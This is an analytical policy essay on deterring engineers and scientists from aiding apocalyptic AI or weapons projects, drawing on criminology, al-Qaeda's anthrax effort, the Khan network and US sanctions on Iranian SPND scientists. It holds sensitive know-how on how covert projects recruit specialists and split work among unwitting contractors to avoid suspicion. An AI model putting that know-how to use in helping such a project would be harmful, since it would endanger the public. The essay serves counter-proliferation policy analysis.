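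In the model, a believer who puts the chance of success at 1% when the project begins will refuse to join if the chance of capture is above 35%. If the team later builds a system that seems to work and he raises his estimate to 5%, he will stay even if capture is certain.

Hired experts also become harder to deter once they have committed a crime, because they may face the same chance of punishment whether they stay or leave. If so, the expected penalty, qL, is the same for both choices, and making it harsher doesn't affect the decision. The expert stays as long as the work is worth more to her than her outside option, which may be worse than before if she gave up a good job to join. Asahara's followers were in a similar position after the first murders.

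A government could persuade her to leave by offering a lighter penalty to members who turn themselves in. Suppose that arrests elsewhere have raised her chance of capture to 30% since she joined. Staying is now worth 10 − 12 = −2 to her, while leaving quietly is worth 6 − 12 = −6, so she stays. She would do better to leave and go to the police if she were guaranteed a penalty of less than 8, which is a fifth of the full penalty.

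Someone who has not yet joined needs a similar assurance that she won't be punished if she refuses. Trager and Zagorcheva define deterrence as a threat combined with an offer of something better if the other person holds back, and deterrence by punishment requires both to be credible. If the police treat everyone who ever attended a group's lectures as a suspect, an engineer who turns down the group's job offer may be punished anyway, so she has less reason to refuse.

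Davis and Jenkins saw a similar problem in US policy towards al-Qaeda. The organisation's members knew the United States wanted to eradicate it, so they could not expect much in return for restraint. A government could hardly promise to leave the leader of an apocalyptic project alone if he merely slowed down, but it could make that promise to an engineer who refused to join. This is one of the better reasons to think specialists are easier to deter than leaders.

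Police have used conditional threats of this kind against street gangs. *Deterrence* (Nagin, 2017), a review of criminological research, describes Boston's Operation Ceasefire. Police called gang members to meetings and warned them that they would respond to any serious violence by seeking every available legal penalty against the whole gang. Similar programmes combine warnings with social services and work in the community.

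*Focused deterrence can reduce crime* (Braga, Turchan and Weisburd, 2026) reviewed 50 evaluations of such programmes and found 23% less crime than in comparison groups. The reduction was 16% in the nine randomised experiments, which are better evidence of cause and effect. But the police in Boston knew which people to warn, whereas a government might not know which engineers a project would approach. It would then have to address the whole profession.

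### The chance of capture and the length of the sentence

In the model, doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of capture. But Nagin concludes that real offenders respond much more to the chance of capture than to the severity of the penalty.

He bases this partly on studies of sharp increases in penalties. In Richmond, Virginia, prosecutors used federal law to seek much longer prison terms for gun crimes, with no apparent deterrent effect. In Florida, young people's offending barely changed when they turned 18 and became subject to adult courts.

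California's "three strikes" law had more effect. Arrest rates were about 20% lower among people who risked 25 years or more in prison for their next serious conviction than among similar people with one fewer such conviction. But the cost of such long sentences probably far exceeded the benefit. In an experiment with people who owed court fines, the threat of even a short time in jail made them considerably more likely to pay, as long as jail was imminent and close to certain.

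Nagin infers that lengthening an already long prison sentence adds little deterrence. If specialists behave like other offenders, raising the penalty for helping an apocalyptic project from 20 years to life would deter them less than giving them good reason to expect to be caught.

One possible explanation is that people who are arrested can lose their jobs, their friends and the respect of their families, whatever sentence they receive. Nagin says that these informal losses may far exceed the legal penalty. They would probably matter a great deal to an AI engineer with a high salary and a professional reputation, and less to a believer who had already cut off his family.

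Tyler reports that decades of research have found no evidence that executions, the most severe penalty, deter crime. The US National Academy of Sciences is more cautious, concluding that the research does not show whether capital punishment raises homicide rates, lowers them or has no effect. The National Institute of Justice quotes this conclusion in *Five Things About Deterrence*.

Severity still matters, because even certain capture would achieve little if nothing unpleasant followed. But a heavy penalty may not deter much when capture is unlikely. Mears and Stafford point out that every punishment has some degree of certainty, severity and speed, and that researchers have usually studied one of these in isolation. They think it is still unclear under what conditions legal punishment deters crime.

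Tyler thinks deterrence has real but usually weak effects. In one study of drug laws, the perceived risk of drug use explained only about 5% of the variation in how much people used. He also cites an estimate that the perceived risk of punishment has little or no effect until it reaches about 30%.

That estimate is a problem for the model, in which the hired expert backs out at a 10% chance of getting caught. If real engineers ignore small risks, a government would have to convince them that they had nearly a one in three chance of getting caught if they joined a secret project. Publicity might convince them for a while. When police advertised a crackdown on drunk driving, offences fell, but they rose again once drivers realised that the chance of getting caught was still low.

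Much of Nagin's best evidence also concerns visible policing, so it is a poor guide to secret technical work. After German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested the country's entire police force in September 1944, street robbery rose sharply, but fraud was less affected. A police patrol would not notice an engineer fine-tuning a model on rented chips, so she is more like a fraudster than a robber. She might worry more about the company that owned the chips.

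Direct evidence on terrorism would be more useful, but there is little of it. Wolfowicz, Campedelli and colleagues (2023), in *Arrests and convictions but not sentence length deter terrorism*, studied 28 European Union countries and reported the same pattern that Nagin finds in ordinary crime. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Imputations, Inverse Hyperbolic Sines, and Impossible Values*, tried to reproduce their results and found that they had filled in missing data without disclosing it. They claimed 420 observations, but at most 180 were real. When he treated the missing data as missing, none of the effects differed significantly from zero. The study should therefore not count as evidence for or against deterrence.

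*Criminal justice interventions for preventing radicalisation, violent extremism and terrorism*, a survey of the available research, found 70 studies, of which 58 dealt with policing and few evaluated courts or prisons.

Punishment can also increase offending. *How Legal Punishment Affects Crime* (2025) identifies 13 ways punishment might influence offending, eight of which would increase it. The evidence for many of them is mixed, and the count doesn't measure their relative strength. But in Aum, a severe penalty helped the leader keep his followers.

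### When someone else can take the job

Trager and Zagorcheva acknowledge that deterring particular individuals slows a group down only if it is short of people willing to fill their roles. They add that this shortage was often limited in the terrorist networks of the time. Tyler gives the example of drug dealing, where a new dealer easily replaces one who goes to prison.

When people are easy to replace, arrests lose more of their effect than threats do. Another dealer can take the place of one who is arrested, but a credible threat also applies to his potential replacements. That is why Trager and Zagorcheva concentrate on deterring whole classes of people whom a group cannot do without. If every qualified engineer fears punishment, the project may have trouble filling the job.

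A secret project also takes a risk each time it approaches someone. Suppose it needs five engineers and half the people it asks say yes. It can expect about five refusals. If each person who refuses has a 2% chance of telling the police, the chance that at least one will is about 10%. If fear of punishment cuts the acceptance rate to one in ten, the project can expect about 45 refusals, and the chance that somebody reports it rises to about 60%.

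Deterrence could therefore expose a project even if it would eventually have filled every post. This works only if the people the project approaches learn enough to be suspicious, because someone who turns down what looks like an ordinary software job has nothing to report.

### Whether fanatical projects select people who cannot be deterred

A project that recruits believers may end up with the people whom threats do not affect. Davis and Jenkins describe how al-Qaeda's recruits typically joined. A dissatisfied man encountered the group's ideas through friends, teachers or preachers, perhaps did some minor tasks for it, and then went to a training camp, where he formed close bonds with other recruits. The organisation could filter and test people along the way. In the model, a project that selects such people selects for a high V.

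Tyler's reading of the research on terrorism supports this objection. He concludes that weighing costs and benefits is not a key reason people join terrorist groups and that a sense of injustice matters more, though he warns that the evidence is not well developed. If he is right, the model may describe the hired expert fairly well but leave out much of what draws a believer in.

Selecting for devotion leaves a project with fewer people to choose from. If 200 people in a country have the skill it needs and one in a hundred of them shares its aim, a project restricted to believers has two candidates instead of 200. Aum accepted this kind of restriction when it put a virologist in charge of growing bacteria. Threats can force a leader to be just as selective, because they scare off hired experts and make him more afraid of informers.

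The objection also depends on devotion being fixed. Davis and Jenkins warn against assuming this, because a person who seems unbending one day may be persuadable on another, and even some killers have retired from terrorism. Someone who has attended only a few meetings may still have a job and friends outside the group, so a threat could deter him before the group has finished testing his loyalty.

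Expertise might also make some believers easier to discourage. An ordinary follower has to take the leader's word that the plan will work, but a good engineer can examine it herself. If she concludes that the chance of success is 1% rather than 5%, the threat of prison begins to matter again. This works only if she is honest with herself about the evidence, which Endo may not have been when he blamed Aum's sprayers.

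The seriousness of the objection depends mainly on how many specialists a project needs. A leader who needs ten engineers but can find only two believers must either recruit outsiders, whom threats may deter, or scale back the plan. If the project needs only one engineer, the leader can choose the more capable of the two believers without recruiting outsiders.

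## Believers, hired experts and helpers who do not know the aim

In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's second-in-command, wrote to a colleague about starting a biological weapons programme. He thought looking for a specialist would be "the fastest, safest, and cheapest way". The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* reproduces the message and describes the search that followed.

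Al-Qaeda wanted to remake the Muslim world rather than cause human extinction, so specialists may have been more willing to help it than they would be to help an apocalyptic AI project. But al-Qaeda sought weapons for mass killing and had to recruit in secret, as such a project would.

### Two scientists for an anthrax programme

The first recruit was Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a microbiologist at a Pakistani government research council. In letters to Zawahiri, Rauf described visiting a high-security laboratory in Europe and trying to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax and vaccines against it. He got neither, but he supplied sketches of a laboratory and a list of the staff and equipment it would need, and he suggested using a charity or private company as cover.

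Rauf also complained about money, understandably, since the programme's initial budget was $2,000 to $4,000. It is unclear whether he wanted payment for himself or only enough to do the work, so he could have been a hired expert or a sympathiser, but he was certainly not an unwitting helper. Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000, unhappy with his results and his attitude. Pakistani intelligence arrested him in December 2001, more than a year after he had left the programme, and released him in 2003 for lack of evidence. His work therefore ended before the arrest and, as far as anyone knows, not because he feared being arrested.

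Al-Qaeda found his replacement through people it already trusted. Hambali, the operational leader of the Southeast Asian group Jemaah Islamiyah, proposed Yazid Sufaat, a fellow member and former captain in the Malaysian army's medical corps. Sufaat was a believer. Before he went to Afghanistan, he had lent his flat to two of the September 11 hijackers and taken part in an operation to bomb churches in Indonesia.

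His scientific credentials were weaker. According to the Washington Examiner's *Al Qaeda’s Anthrax Scientist*, he completed a bachelor's degree in biological sciences at a Californian university in 1987. He spent several months in 2001 trying to grow anthrax in a laboratory near Kandahar.

Accounts differ on how far Sufaat got. Harmouch (2026) writes that Rauf and Sufaat obtained anthrax strains and that only the American invasion stopped them. Rauf's letters contradict the claim about him. The Combating Terrorism Center says only that a microbiologist like Sufaat could have isolated a dangerous strain from infected Afghan cattle. Sullivan reports in *War in Afghanistan halted al-Qaida weapons program* that American and Malaysian officials described the work as still at an early "conceptual" stage. The former CIA officer Mowatt-Larssen calls the project sophisticated in *Al Qaeda Weapons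 of Mass Destruction Threat*, but he is describing its management and ambition more than its results. It seems unlikely that Sufaat had a usable weapon or was close to one.

The invasion forced him to abandon the laboratory in October 2001, but he tried to restart the work in Indonesia. Malaysian police arrested him that December. The government held him for almost seven years and released him in 2008, saying that he had shown remorse.

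In 2017 the authorities jailed him again, this time for recruiting for al-Qaeda, according to The New Arab's *Malaysia releases scientist who tried to build biological weapons for Bin Laden*. The US State Department's *Country Report on Terrorism 2019* records three prison terms since 2001. Malay Mail (2019) reported that when he was released in November 2019, an intelligence source again described him as "repented". The police were less trusting this time and made him wear a tracking device, obey a night curfew and do without a phone or the internet. HSToday had earlier reported their warning that he remained a security risk.

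A long detention kept Sufaat out of laboratories, but it did not end his loyalty to al-Qaeda or deter him from returning to the cause. To stop a believer like him, a government may therefore have to keep him locked up or under watch.

### Why engineers join violent groups

Sufaat studied biology, but engineering is the most common subject among graduates in violent Islamist groups. The sociologists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog collected information on 404 members of such groups in the Muslim world. They could identify the university subject of 178, and 78 of these (44%) had studied engineering, compared with about 18% of male students in the countries for which they had data. *Engineers of Jihad* (2009), the Carnegie Endowment's summary of a talk by Hertog, describes engineers as three times as prevalent as other graduates.

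Missing information could have inflated the 44% if news reports were more likely to mention engineering degrees than other degrees. But even if none of the remaining 226 members were engineers, engineers would make up 19% of the sample, compared with about 3.5% of working men in the same countries.

Hertog found no evidence that these groups recruit engineers to build bombs. Recruiters cared more about personal trust than technical skill, a few people made most of the bombs, and many of the engineers in Hamas held non-technical management jobs.

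Frustrated ambition is a more plausible explanation. Engineering degrees carry great prestige in the Middle East, and from the 1970s many graduates could not find the careers they had been led to expect. In Saudi Arabia, however, engineers could easily find good jobs, and few radicals were engineers, as Good Authority's *This is the group that's surprisingly prone to violent extremism* points out. The Saudi evidence is thin, because Gambetta and Hertog could identify what only 20 of the militants had studied, and two of those 20 were engineers. Cherif (2016), reviewing their later book, also notes that the theory fits militants from Western countries less well. Few of those militants had been to university, but 13 of the 22 whose subjects Gambetta and Hertog could trace had studied engineering.

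Gambetta and Hertog therefore think personality matters too, because engineering attracts more than its share of people who dislike ambiguity and want an orderly society, and violent Islamism appeals to the same tastes. This would explain why engineers also turn up in far-right groups but were almost absent from far-left ones outside the Middle East. The evidence is indirect, since it comes largely from surveys of the political and religious views of American academics and students, not from tests of militants. According to Reading Religion's review of *Engineers of Jihad*, the book also reports that engineers are less likely than other members to defect from violent religious groups.

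These explanations suggest different policies. A good job might keep a frustrated engineer out of a violent group, but it would do less for one who joined because he liked its vision of society. If people like him are also less likely to leave, offers of leniency would persuade fewer of them. Only a minuscule share of engineers join violent groups, and most of those in the sample came of age in economies very different from the market for AI specialists.

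If Hertog is right about recruitment, these groups had many engineers but had not chosen them for particular skills. Al-Qaeda's anthrax programme ended up with a trusted man who had a bachelor's degree, much as Aum's had ended up with a virologist.

### A nuclear engineer who sympathised

Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood had far more experience than Sufaat. He had studied nuclear engineering in Britain, turned down lucrative jobs abroad, worked on Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme and designed a reactor that could make enough plutonium for two or three weapons a year. *Pakistani Nuclear Scientists* (Albright and Higgins, 2002) describes him as a supporter of the Taliban who considered Pakistan's nuclear capability the property of all Muslims. He had also written a treatise on how the world would end.

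Mahmood left the government's nuclear programme in 1999. By some accounts he resigned in protest at Pakistan's willingness to sign a treaty banning nuclear tests. By others, Pakistani intelligence, worried by his views, had him moved to a desk job, and he felt betrayed. The transfer sensibly took a man with extreme opinions away from a reactor. But in the terms of the model set out earlier, it also lowered the value of his outside option, and it gave him less reason to care what the state thought of him.

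In 2000 he and a retired colleague, Chaudiri Abdul Majeed, set up a charity to work in Afghanistan. It raised money for a flour mill and textbooks and planned roads, farms and mines, all of which depended on the Taliban's goodwill. Al-Qaeda also had reason to be interested in him. Its weapons researcher had asked whether the group could learn more from "our Pakistani friends", according to another Combating Terrorism Center article.

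In August 2001 the two men talked with Osama bin Laden and Zawahiri for two or three days. Bin Laden said he had access to radioactive material, and they reportedly told him it could not be made into a nuclear bomb. The US government says Mahmood also explained what facilities a weapons programme would need. Mahmood denied discussing nuclear weapons and said he had gone to ask for $3 million for development projects.

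Pakistani officials argued that he could not have done much harm, because building a bomb takes dozens of people and neither man had made weapons. Albright and Higgins call this an especially weak argument, since people with no experience making weapons had helped other countries' secret programmes. Both sides may have a point, because an adviser can save a project from serious mistakes but can't do the work of all the other people it needs.

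Pakistan detained Mahmood on 23 October 2001 at the request of the United States. That December the US government imposed sanctions on him, Majeed and the charity, and the UN Security Council and many countries, including Pakistan, froze their assets. Pakistani officials concluded that the two scientists had broken a secrecy oath, an offence punishable by up to seven years in prison. But the government declined to prosecute, reportedly because a trial would be embarrassing and might reveal nuclear secrets. Instead, it kept them under something close to house arrest. A friend of Mahmood's believed he would have been willing to make a radiological weapon, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, if the September 11 attacks had not ended his plans.

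Other Pakistani scientists were more cautious. According to press reports that Albright and Higgins cite, representatives of the Taliban and al-Qaeda approached at least ten nuclear scientists in the two years before November 2001. Several accepted but said they would need their government's permission to work in Afghanistan. It is not known whether they received it. Even so, a scientist who insists on asking his employer first is of little use to a secret project, and he might expose it.

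### The suppliers in the Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's enrichment laboratory until 2001, found technical help much more easily. He sold other countries the technology for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. His network had a factory in Malaysia, a front company in Dubai and people working for it in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, according to Iran Watch's *Abdul Qadeer Khan*.

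Some of Khan's suppliers were old acquaintances. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Rogues' gallery* (2006) describes Friedrich Tinner, the head of a Swiss vacuum-technology firm, as a close friend of Khan's. Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman, had studied with Khan in Delft. There is little evidence that these men shared a cause with Libya or Pakistan. Khan offered their businesses orders, and friendship may have made them more willing to accept.

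Daniel Geiges, an engineer in South Africa, had worked on a nuclear order for two years before he realised that the customers must be in the Middle East. He told the journalist Steve Coll that he carried on because he had calculated that the equipment would produce enough material for about one bomb a year, and at that rate the buyers would need some 200 years to catch up with Israel (recounted in Carnegie Endowment, 2006).

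Geiges began with at most a partial idea of what he was making and continued once he understood. He could do so without supporting the aim because he had convinced himself that his contribution was too small to matter. An engineer who doubted that an apocalyptic AI project could succeed could use the same excuse. Nobody expected a Libyan bomb to hit Geiges, however, and the excuse would be harder for the engineer to use if she thought the project had even a small chance of killing her own family.

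Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco admitted to knowingly helping Libya's nuclear weapons effort from the late 1990s until June 2003, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*. By then they were also co-operating with American officials. Swiss prosecutors said there was evidence that the family had altered centrifuge parts bound for Libya so that they would not work, as Libya Business News' *3 Swiss guilty of aiding Libyan nuclear program* (2012) reports. A project that hires experts who do not share its aim risks being betrayed by them, and it may not notice when this happens.

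The penalties were mild for work on nuclear weapons. The sons received sentences of 50 and 41 months, almost exactly the time they had already spent in custody, and their father received a suspended term (AFP, *Switzerland sentences three AQ Khan network affiliates*, 2012). A Dutch court sentenced Slebos to a year in prison, eight months of it suspended, and fined him and his companies €197,500 for sending goods to Pakistan without licences (Slijper, *Key Khan network middleman convicted*, 2005). Geiges pleaded guilty in 2008, while gravely ill with cancer, and agreed to testify against others. His former boss, Gerhard Wisser, had received an 18-year sentence, all of it suspended (Associated Press, 2008). These men could hardly have known in the 1990s how lenient the courts would be, but a supplier who follows such cases today would not find the penalties very frightening.

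### Specialists who refused

In 2001 Sufaat asked a relative of Hambali's who worked in the microbiology division of an Indonesian institute to help restart the anthrax programme. The man refused, so a family tie to a terrorist leader was not enough to recruit him. The Combating Terrorism Center account, which relies on interviews with intelligence officers who had been involved in questioning Sufaat and Hambali, does not give his reason. He may have feared arrest, since the United States was by then at war with al-Qaeda, or he may have been appalled.

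Dunn writes that some members of Jemaah Islamiyah were not prepared to help al-Qaeda acquire biological weapons, partly because they feared that an attack would bring all-out retaliation. If true, this would be striking, because they already belonged to a violent group. But his only source is a remark by one unnamed participant at an American workshop on deterring al-Qaeda. And the group as a whole did not refuse, since its operational leader supplied al-Qaeda with Sufaat.

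The fear that Dunn describes also differs from a scientist's fear of prison. Members of Jemaah Islamiyah who worried about retaliation were presumably thinking of what would happen to their movement. The leader of an apocalyptic project would not worry about that, but his engineers might if they had joined for some other reason.

*Deterrence and Al-Qa’ida* (Payne, Scheber and colleagues, 2012) includes technical specialists among the outsiders al-Qaeda would probably need to acquire a weapon of mass destruction. It argues that losing the support of such outsiders could help deter the leadership from attempting an attack at all. Threatening specialists with punishment could therefore also deter the leaders, who would doubt that an attack could succeed without the specialists' help (deterrence by denial).

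### Helpers who do not know

An unwitting helper does not realise that the work is forbidden, so longer prison sentences and more arrests cannot deter her until she learns what the work is for.

The Khan network relied on ordinary commerce as well as willing suppliers. Its Malaysian factory bought aluminium through a Singapore company, which got it from several suppliers in Europe and Russia, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles*. Some of the goods were on international lists of items with both nuclear and civilian uses. But a metal dealer several steps away from the factory would have had little way of knowing what the order was for.

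A leader can create the same ignorance inside a project by dividing the work into small pieces. Mowatt-Larssen reports that al-Qaeda's senior leaders managed its most ambitious weapons work themselves and kept lower ranks strictly apart from it. In an AI project, one contractor might clean data, another might make an agent restart after a crash, and a third might improve the agent's ability to plan long tasks. Banks and software companies routinely commission the same kinds of work, so the contractors would have little reason to be suspicious.

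Secrecy of this kind makes the work worse because people who do not know what a system is for cannot point out that its design is wrong, and they cannot talk to each other about parts that do not fit. The resulting errors compound. In an invented example, a system has five parts, and each contractor working alone has a 90% chance of making one that works with the rest. If their mistakes are independent, all five will fit only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If people who knew the whole design could raise the chance for each part to 98%, all five would fit about 90% of the time.

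Somebody also has to assemble the pieces and check that the result does what the leader wants. That person will usually learn the aim and needs to be among the most capable people in the project. Dividing the work leaves fewer specialists whom threats can deter, but it makes the project depend more heavily on those few.

A warning can give an unwitting helper enough knowledge to refuse. It has to come early, because Geiges carried on after two years of work had given him a stake in the contract. It also has to be specific. Engineers might be able to act on a warning about clients who hide the end user or forbid contractors to speak to one another, but a general warning that criminals might misuse AI gives them nothing to act on.

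Employers and suppliers can ask questions that an individual contractor would not think of. If the law requires a company to find out who its customers are and what the work is for, it can threaten punishment against someone who knows about that duty, even if nobody at the company knows about the project. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed making cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report some training of large AI models. Such checks would probably miss a small team altering an open-weight model on its own machines.

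Customers can also lie. Khan's deputy used a computer company in Dubai as cover for shipping centrifuge parts, and Mahmood's charity did real relief work, so a supplier who asked what it did would have received a partly true answer. Checks therefore need to cover where the goods or computing go after the first buyer. They will still miss some well-disguised projects, but a false identity takes time and money, and investigators can later disprove the lies it requires.

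### What AI researchers believe and what they refuse

Surveys have asked AI researchers far more often about the likelihood of human extinction than about whether they would welcome it. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and found that at least 38% gave a chance of 10% or more to outcomes as bad as human extinction. These answers measure worry and don't show how many believers an apocalyptic project could find.

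The available estimates of that number are anecdotal. Andrew Critch, co-author of the taxonomy of omnicidal futures described earlier, recalled that more than 5% of the AI professionals he had discussed extinction risk with argued that extinction by AI would be morally acceptable, and that about another 5% argued it would be good. They were not a representative sample of the profession, and some may have been arguing for fun. Even a sincere believer in AI succession might be horrified by a plan to kill people.

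Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed more than 500 machine-learning researchers in 2019 and found overwhelming opposition to work on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The researchers objected much less to other military uses, especially logistics. Many of them apparently judge a project by its purpose, which might keep them from joining an apocalyptic one, but only if they knew its aim.

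People may also act differently from how they answer a survey. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, but only about a dozen were reported to have resigned over it. Google decided not to renew the contract, so the others got their way without having to leave. The leader of an apocalyptic project would not give in to a petition, and his engineers could stop the work only by leaving or by reporting him.

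## Prosecution and sanctions against individual specialists

On 22 March 2019 the US Treasury and State Departments designated 14 people and 17 entities linked to SPND, an Iranian weapons research body, to deter young scientists from working there. Designation places a person or organisation on a sanctions list, which typically freezes their assets and bars dealings with them or travel.

SPND's founder, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, had led Iran's secret nuclear weapons programme until its leaders halted it in late 2003. The official announcements, reproduced in The Iran Primer's *U.S. Sanctions Iranians Linked to Nuclear Program*, put SPND's workforce at up to 1,500, including many veterans of the old programme. American officials believed Iran was keeping the team together in case it wanted a bomb later. At that day's briefing, transcribed in the State Department's *Senior Administration Officials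 on Iran* (2019), one official hoped to make it hard for SPND to recruit "the next generation of illicit nuclear weapons scientists". Another warned young researchers that any association with SPND would make them "radioactive".

The SPND case is the clearest example of a government using sanctions to deter specialists from joining a weapons body, rather than to punish its leaders. However, SPND worked for a state and could offer scientists a respectable career at home, which an apocalyptic AI project could not.

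### How a designation reaches a scientist

Sa'id Borji, an expert in explosives and metals, was one of the 14. The State Department had sanctioned SPND in August 2014. In 2019 the Treasury sanctioned a research group under SPND's control, and then Borji for supporting that group. A 2005 presidential order let the Treasury do this without proving in court that he had committed a crime. Under the order, officials can designate anyone they find to have helped spread weapons of mass destruction, or to have supported someone already on the list.

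Sanctions freeze any property the scientist has in the United States and bar Americans from doing business with him. A foreign bank that knowingly handles a significant transaction for him risks being sanctioned itself, so it has good reason to turn him away. The officials also expected him to struggle to travel, attend conferences or do research at foreign universities. Much of this depends on stigma, because a foreign university may decide that inviting him is not worth the trouble.

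An asset freeze takes nothing from a specialist who has no assets abroad. Physics Today's *Iranian scientists persevere under renewed sanctions* (2019) mentions an Iranian physicist whose relatively good salary had fallen to about $400 a month. Few people on that income have savings in the United States. In the same article, Reza Mansouri, a physicist and former deputy minister, estimated that only about 10% of Iran's 100,000 researchers look for partners in other countries.

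A student who hopes to emigrate has more to lose, because a few years at SPND could rule out a career abroad. Mansouri estimated that 80% of Sharif University of Technology's bachelor's graduates leave Iran, and 90% of those in physics. The officials were therefore right to address their warning to the young, who had not yet chosen between working at SPND and emigrating.

The officials had much less to offer the people they had just sanctioned. Reporters asked several times what those scientists could do to get off the list. One official replied only that there was "a very, very high bar" and later declined to discuss the criteria. Scientists not yet listed had a reason to leave SPND, because they might still avoid sanctions. Borji, who was already listed, had that reason only if he could expect the government to remove him from the list after he left.

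### Later rounds and the missing evidence on recruitment

The United States went on naming people connected to Iran's nuclear and weapons research.

| Date | People named | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 14 linked to SPND | Full sanctions |
| March 2020 | 5 veterans of the old weapons programme | Export restrictions |
| May 2020 | 2 officials in the uranium enrichment programme | Full sanctions |
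| September 2020 | 5 nuclear scientists | Export restrictions |
| December 2020 | The director of an SPND group involved in chemical weapons research | Full sanctions |
| May 2025 | 3 linked to SPND | Full sanctions |
| October 2025 | 5 linked to SPND | Full sanctions |

The export restrictions were much weaker. They limited what the scientists could import from the United States but did not shut them out of the financial system, according to Bodetti and Lincy (2020) in *The Academic Pipeline to Iran’s Nuclear Program*. Pompeo (2020), in *Constraining Iranian Nuclear Scientists*, still repeated the earlier warning that one of the two paths open to Iranian scientists carried a financial and reputational risk. By May 2025 the stated aim had broadened to "delay and degrade" SPND's ability to do nuclear weapons research, according to the State Department's *U.S. Sanctions Related to Iranian Nuclear-Related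 Research with Potential Military Applications* (2025).

In September 2026, during a war that had begun in February, the United States sanctioned another 13 people and organisations that officials accused of helping Iran obtain weapons and components (Shalal, 2026, *US imposes sanctions on 13 tied to Iran weapons procurement*). This round targeted suppliers more than scientists choosing a career.

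No published study has measured whether any of this made it harder for SPND to recruit. A researcher would need to know how many people applied, how good they were and what SPND had to pay them, and Iran does not publish this information.

The careers of senior staff give little sign that sanctions drove people away. The Treasury sanctioned Reza Mozaffarinia in 2013 for his work for Iran's defence ministry, and he later became SPND's director, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2025). Another man on the October 2025 list had recently become head of an SPND group under sanctions since 2019, so the risk was public when he took the job. The Washington Free Beacon's *Trump Admin Targets Iranian Nuclear Scientists in New Round of Sanctions* named Mohammad Reza Mehdipur as one of the three people sanctioned in May 2025. He had also been one of the 14 sanctioned in 2019. But these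 men were already well into their careers, and a student who quietly took a job elsewhere would not appear in any sanctions announcement.

SPND's junior staff also had little reason to expect a listing. The rounds from 2019 to 2025 placed full sanctions on about 22 people linked to the organisation. Adding all ten scientists under export restrictions brings the total to 32, about 2% of 1,500. The risk was higher for group heads and lower for new recruits. If people respond more to the certainty of a penalty than to its severity, as criminologists have found, a 2% chance of losing access to foreign banks was unlikely to deter many recruits.

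Smaller but more certain penalties do seem to have changed scientists' behaviour. Under US rules introduced in 2015, Europeans who had recently been to Iran could no longer enter the United States without a visa. The president of Iran's physics society told Physics Today that some scientists had cancelled trips to Iranian conferences because of this. Hammond (2023), in *Science and Sanctions*, describes the same problem in North Korea, where he has studied a volcano with local scientists since 2011. The United States applied a similar rule to visitors to North Korea in 2019, and he found it increasingly difficult to recruit colleagues willing to give up visa-free travel to America.

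These scientists risked only an inconvenience, but the rule applied to everyone who made the trip. They were doing lawful research and could easily choose another project, so they resemble hired experts much more than believers. The rule also discouraged work that governments had approved.

### Javad Rahighi and the problem of mistakes

In June 2010 the UN Security Council added one individual, the nuclear physicist Javad Rahighi, to its list of people involved in Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. The Council described him as the head of a nuclear technology centre in Esfahan. Rahighi said this was a mistake. According to Physics Today's *Sanctions on Iran slow science, slam a scientist* (2010), he had worked at the centre from 1986 to 1991 but said he had never run it, and he learned of his listing from television.

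The European Union sanctioned Rahighi in 2008 and rejected his appeal. Colleagues in Iran supported him, and one who had worked with him for many years said that he had never had anything to do with uranium enrichment. A UN spokesperson said only that the case rested on confidential information, so outsiders could not verify the accusation. Yousef Makdisi, an American physicist who had helped with a letter on his behalf, pointed out that nobody could verify Rahighi's innocence.

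The UN lifted its sanctions on the Iranian physicist Rahighi under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. But in November 2018 Danish police held him for two days at Copenhagen airport and in a jail, apparently because they thought he was still under sanctions. Physics Today's *Iranian physicist erroneously detained in Denmark* (2018) reports that Denmark's foreign ministry later called the detention a "regrettable misunderstanding".

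In autumn 2025 the old UN sanctions came back into force because Britain, France and Germany had found Iran in breach of the agreement. The UK government's *UK reimposes UN sanctions on Iran* (2025) lists "Javad Rahiqi" among the 121 restored names and still describes him as head of the Esfahan centre. His return to the list does not mean that anyone had found new evidence against him, since it also includes Fakhrizadeh and the general Qasem Soleimani, who both died in 2020.

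Mistakes of this kind harm the person concerned and also weaken deterrence. In the earlier model, the hired expert is deterred if her chance of punishment for joining exceeds 10%, assuming she is safe if she refuses. If she has a 5% chance of being put on a sanctions list anyway because she works in a suspicious field, the chance of punishment for joining must exceed 15% to deter her.

A government could reduce the problem by publishing its evidence and giving people a realistic way to appeal, but it may be unwilling to do so when the evidence comes from spies. In the Iranian case, some of the names came from an archive that Israeli agents had taken from Tehran, and State Department officials said they had checked the names through their own procedures.

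### Whether isolation keeps scientists available

Sanctions might also help a weapons programme by keeping scientists at home. The political scientist John Mueller made this argument in *Atomic Obsession* (2009), drawing on Jacques Hymans's research on why nuclear weapons projects fail. In the passage that Econlib (2012) reproduces, Mueller writes that scientists in an open country often join research institutes abroad, which makes them less able, and perhaps less willing, to work on secret projects at home. Sanctions cut off these opportunities. Mueller considers this important because a bomb is likely to fail unless a first-rate team designs it.

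The model supports his reasoning. If sanctions make every job outside the weapons programme worse, a scientist needs less persuading to join it. A threat aimed only at people who join has the opposite effect. His argument is therefore strongest against measures that fall on a whole country or discipline.

In 2010, Hadi Hadizadeh, a nuclear physicist in Mashhad, told Physics Today that Western countries were refusing visas to Iranian doctoral students in nuclear physics and that he was encouraging people not to enter the field. If many followed his advice, Iran would have had fewer nuclear physicists to recruit in later years. The visa refusals would also have made it harder for those who had already qualified to leave the country.

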